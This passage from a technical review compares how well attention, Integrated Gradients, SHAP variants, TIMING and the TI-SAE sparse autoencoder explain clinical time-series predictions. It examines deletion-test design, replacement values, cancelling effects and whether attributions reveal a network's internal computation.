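The studies also seem to disagree about attention, which came out best in the first but was often behind Integrated Gradients in the second. This is partly because they tested different things. Yeo and colleagues used the network's attention weights without weighting them by gradients, and such weights can change markedly between training runs. The deletion method also matters. Plain attention beat Integrated Gradients on three of four networks when the researchers removed measurements entirely, but on only one when they replaced them with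 the nearest value.

A likely reason is that removing a lactate result also removes the evidence that staff ordered the test, while replacing its value keeps that evidence. Attention weights can reflect both the value and whether the test was done. Integrated Gradients, as set up in this study, compared each value with the variable's median, so its scores did not reflect whether a test had been done.

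### Unreal patients and convenient replacements

Like the interventional value function, a deletion test can create records unlike any real patient's, such as one in which the heart rate jumps up and down from hour to hour. The model's prediction may then change in response to the jumps.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) used synthetic data in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, so they knew which cells carried the signal and could replace deleted cells with fresh draws from the original distribution. In most cases, the methods whose deletions reduced accuracy fastest were among the worst at identifying the cells that carried the signal. For LSTMs, deleting a method's top-ranked cells had about the same effect as deleting cells at random.

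The tested methods, which included GradientSHAP, DeepSHAP and a sampling version of Shapley values, often found the right time step but highlighted nearly every variable in it. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a network need not use every informative cell, so an explanation that leaves some out may still be faithful. Highlighting cells that contain only noise is harder to defend when the network classifies more than 95% of examples correctly.

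Forward filling creates the opposite error, in which an important input appears not to matter. Suppose a network uses the highest lactate in the window, and six hourly cells hold the same result of 5.0. Deleting any five of them leaves the prediction unchanged. An explanation that correctly ranks these six cells first therefore gets a comprehensiveness of zero until the deletion test removes the sixth. Deleting a blood test result together with its copies would avoid this.

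The replacement value can also give one method an advantage. The table shows average comprehensiveness for the same type of Transformer across three prediction tasks and both databases.

| Method | Measurement removed | Replaced with the median | Replaced with the nearest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.191 | 0.085 | 0.053 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.112 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| DynaMask | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.019 |
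| TimeSHAP | 0.038 | 0.058 | 0.009 |

Integrated Gradients does best when deleted inputs are replaced with the median, which was also its reference. Yeo and colleagues had tried zero too but kept the median because it scored better. Kim and colleagues similarly evaluated DeltaSHAP using the method's own forward-filled reference. Using the same reference in the method and the test is reasonable if the question concerns that reference, but it does not fairly compare methods used to answer different questions. PyHealth replaces deleted inputs with zero by default, with the mean and added noise as options. A study should report results for at least two replacements and say which methods share their reference with the test.

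### Opposite effects that cancel

Deleting many inputs at once is also a problem when some raise the prediction and others lower it, because their effects can cancel. Suppose four measurements contribute +0.20, −0.20, +0.05 and +0.04 to an additive score. An explanation that ranks them by absolute size puts the first two at the top, and deleting both leaves the score unchanged. A poor explanation puts the last two at the top, and deleting those changes the score by 0.09, so the test rates the poor explanation higher.

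Jang and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2025. Their cumulative prediction difference deletes the inputs one at a time, starting with the largest absolute attribution, and adds up the size of every change:

$$\mathrm{CPD}(x)=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\bigl\lVert F(x_k^{\uparrow})-F(x_{k+1}^{\uparrow})\bigr\rVert_1 .$$

Here $x_k^{\uparrow}$ is the record after $k$ deletions, $F$ gives the class probabilities, and the double bars mean the sum of absolute differences. In the example, the good ranking now gets 0.40 and the poor one 0.09. With two classes, the published measure doubles both numbers, because any rise in the probability of death is matched by an equal fall in the probability of survival. A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation, deletes the lowest-ranked inputs first and should stay small.

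The cancellation has a large effect in practice. In the MIMIC-III test from the previous section, deleting the top tenth of the cells by absolute Integrated Gradients attribution changed only 2.6% of the predicted classes. When Jang and colleagues ranked the same attributions by signed value, deleting the top tenth changed 14.5%, because the deleted cells now pushed the prediction in the same direction. The cumulative measure, however, fell from 0.342 for the absolute ranking to 0.248 for the signed one.

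The order of deletion can inflate the cumulative measure. Suppose a patient's log-odds are 0, and four measurements contribute +2, +2, −2 and −2. Deleting the two positive ones first moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.12, 0.02, 0.12 and back to 0.50, a total change of 0.96. Alternating between positive and negative moves it from 0.50 to 0.12 and back twice, a total of 1.52. Jang and colleagues therefore warn against using the signs to choose the order. Because the measure adds up every change, it also includes the network's erratic responses to unrealistic records in full.

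They also introduced TIMING, an explanation method that modifies Integrated Gradients for time series. Ordinary Integrated Gradients scales the whole record up from zero at once. TIMING keeps randomly chosen stretches of the record at their real values while scaling the rest, and averages the gradients over many random choices. This keeps the intermediate records closer to real patient records, but the attributions are no longer guaranteed to add up to the change in prediction.

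TIMING had the highest cumulative difference over 50 deletions, 0.366, compared with 0.327 for GradientSHAP and 0.052 for DynaMask. It took about 0.04 seconds per patient. Its lead depends on what replaces the deleted values. In a test that deleted 10% of the cells, TIMING scored 0.597 and GradientSHAP scored 0.522 when the replacements were zeros, which TIMING also uses as its reference. Both scored 0.250 when the replacements were averages.

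### A perfect score with a misleading sign

None of these tests checks whether an attribution's sign matches the sign of the model's slope. In the blood pressure example from the section on the impossibility theorem, a patient with a pressure of 60 had an attribution of +0.4 against a reference of 80. Replacing 60 with 80 lowers the score by 0.4, which matches the attribution exactly, so the attribution passes the test even though the slope at 60 is negative. PyHealth does use signs, reversing them before it ranks the inputs of a patient predicted to be negative, but it still tests what happens when an input is removed, which is the comparison reading.

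Deletion tests do not measure clinical effects either. For the patient who had a glucose of 140 after a breakfast containing 100 g of carbohydrates, the predicted probability of diabetes was 0.02. Removing the breakfast from the predictor's input raises the probability to about 0.61. The carbohydrate record would therefore easily pass a deletion test, even though eating carbohydrates does not protect anyone from diabetes.

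Yeo and colleagues separately checked medical plausibility by testing whether highly ranked cells tended to be abnormal according to SOFA, a standard score of organ failure. For the Transformer, the area under the ROC curve was 0.545 for Integrated Gradients and 0.512 for TimeSHAP, barely above the 0.502 of a random ranking. But a network may rely on normal values as evidence that a patient is safe, and this check counts a high rank for such values as an error. It also ignores the sign of each attribution, so it does not show whether changing a measurement would help the patient.

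### Two networks that compute the same function

Even exact Shapley values that pass every deletion test don't show how a network computes its output. The Shapley formula uses only the scores $v(S)$, and each score comes from the network's outputs on records built with a chosen value function and reference. Two networks that give the same output for every input therefore have the same scores and Shapley values, although their internal calculations can differ.

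For example, let $h$ and $l$ be heart rate and lactate in standard units, and let a risk score be the larger of the two. Two small networks can compute it, each with one hidden ReLU unit:

$$A(h,l)=l+\mathrm{ReLU}(h-l),\qquad B(h,l)=h+\mathrm{ReLU}(l-h).$$

Network A starts with lactate and, if heart rate is higher, adds the difference. Network B starts with heart rate and, if lactate is higher, adds the difference. Suppose a patient has heart rate $h=1$ and lactate $l=3$, and the reference is zero for both.

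| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the hidden unit | 0 | 2 |
| Score | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley value of heart rate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of lactate | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Score with the hidden unit switched off | 3 | 1 |

Heart rate adds 1 to the score when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.5 in both networks. But switching off the hidden unit doesn't change network A's score and cuts network B's from 3 to 1, a difference that no Shapley calculation on the inputs could have predicted.

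The same limit applies to deletion tests, which also only run the network on altered records, and to Integrated Gradients and TIMING, which use the gradients of the same function. DeepLIFT is an exception. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that it can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. But these differences come from how DeepLIFT passes credit through the layers, and do not by themselves show which steps a network took.

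Networks A and B give every patient the same score, so a hospital has no reason to care about their internal differences if "reasoning" means the rule that connects measurements to the score. Repeated queries can test that rule. The internal steps matter to someone who wants to edit the network, monitor its activity, or retrain part of it on new data. They also matter for any claim that a network "recognized" kidney failure and then raised the risk. A large attribution for creatinine is compatible with that claim, but also with a network in which nothing represents kidney failure.

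### Sparse autoencoders for clinical time-series models

Finding such a counterpart requires looking inside the network. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity from a long list of components, only a few of which can be active at once. Researchers hope that people can recognize what each component represents. The approach was developed mainly on language models, and Yeo and colleagues adapted it to hospital records as the Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoder (TI-SAE).

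TI-SAE leaves the trained network unchanged and arranges the internal vectors of one layer in a grid of hours and variables. It approximates the vector for variable $v$ at hour $t$ as

$$\hat H_{t,v}=b+\sum_{k=1}^{1280}a_k(t)\,w_{k,v}\,p_k .$$

Here $a_k(t)$ is the activity of component $k$ at that hour, $w_{k,v}$ is its weight on the variable, $p_k$ is the vector it contributes, and $b$ is a constant. Each component can use at most three variables when rebuilding the vectors and can be active in at most four bell-shaped time windows, the "islands" in the method's name. A separately trained selector then weights the windows to reproduce the network's prediction.

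A language model names each component from its variables and from example patients. It labeled one component, which combines rising creatinine and blood urea nitrogen with falling urine output, "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria" (oliguria is low urine output). Patients with this component active had about five times the odds of death. Four experienced clinicians rated 30 labels on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average ratings were between 4.07 and 4.40.

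On the benchmark described above, TI-SAE had a comprehensiveness of 0.149 on MIMIC-III and 0.102 on MIMIC-IV, better than attention or any of the Shapley-based methods. It did best on four of five network designs. But when the test replaced deleted values with the median instead of the nearest value, Integrated Gradients did better than TI-SAE on four of the five.

Yeo and colleagues tested the inside of the network more directly by removing components. They rebuilt its internal activity without the 26 components that the selector ranked highest, then ran the rest of the network on the result. The predicted risk changed by 0.170 on average, compared with 0.099 when they removed 26 of the selected components at random. This resembles switching off the hidden unit in networks A and B, although the rebuilt activity only approximates the original.

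The components were also fairly reproducible. When the researchers retrained TI-SAE with other random seeds, 77% of matched components shared at least two of their three main variables, compared with 1.2% of randomly matched components. Agreement on which patients activated a component was weaker, with a correlation of 0.41.

The components are readable largely because of TI-SAE's design, so it is doubtful that the network itself is organized this way. A training penalty encourages each component to stay within one organ system. With the penalty, 92% of components had at least two variables from the same system, compared with 37% without it. Removing the penalty raised comprehensiveness from 0.149 to 0.184, so the network may mix organ systems more than the components suggest. Removing the time windows barely changed comprehensiveness (0.145), so the deletion test provides almost no evidence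 that a component was active at a particular time.

The choice of layer raises a similar concern. For a pretrained version of the Transformer, the earliest of the four layers gave a comprehensiveness of 0.216. The researchers chose the next layer, which gave 0.091, because the cells highlighted from the earliest layer agreed with SOFA little better than chance on several tasks. This choice makes sense for producing explanations that doctors can follow, but it favors explanations that match medical expectations over ones that better match the network's behavior.

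On STraTS, another Transformer design, TI-SAE scored only 0.016, against 0.067 for Integrated Gradients. TI-SAE relies on differences between variables, which STraTS blurs by repeatedly averaging its internal vectors. Replacing the averaging with a more common design improved TI-SAE's score on one task from 0.015 to 0.044, but a hospital cannot redesign a network just to explain it.

The written explanations are the least convincing part of the evidence. A language model turned TI-SAE's components and Integrated Gradients' top cells into short texts about 50 patients. By majority vote, the clinicians preferred TI-SAE's texts for clinical concepts in 39 cases and Integrated Gradients' texts in four. They called 42 of the 50 pairs a tie on faithfulness. When the researchers removed the component labels, a language model acting as judge preferred TI-SAE in 24 cases and Integrated Gradients in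 23. When they let a language model group Integrated Gradients' cells into concepts for each patient, Integrated Gradients won 39 to 11. Much of TI-SAE's advantage therefore comes from good medical prose, which a language model can write from almost any list of measurements.

TI-SAE also examines only one layer at a time. It can suggest that information about failing kidneys is present in that layer, and removing a component can show that later layers use it. Finding out how earlier layers calculate that information from creatinine and urine output would require further experiments on those layers.
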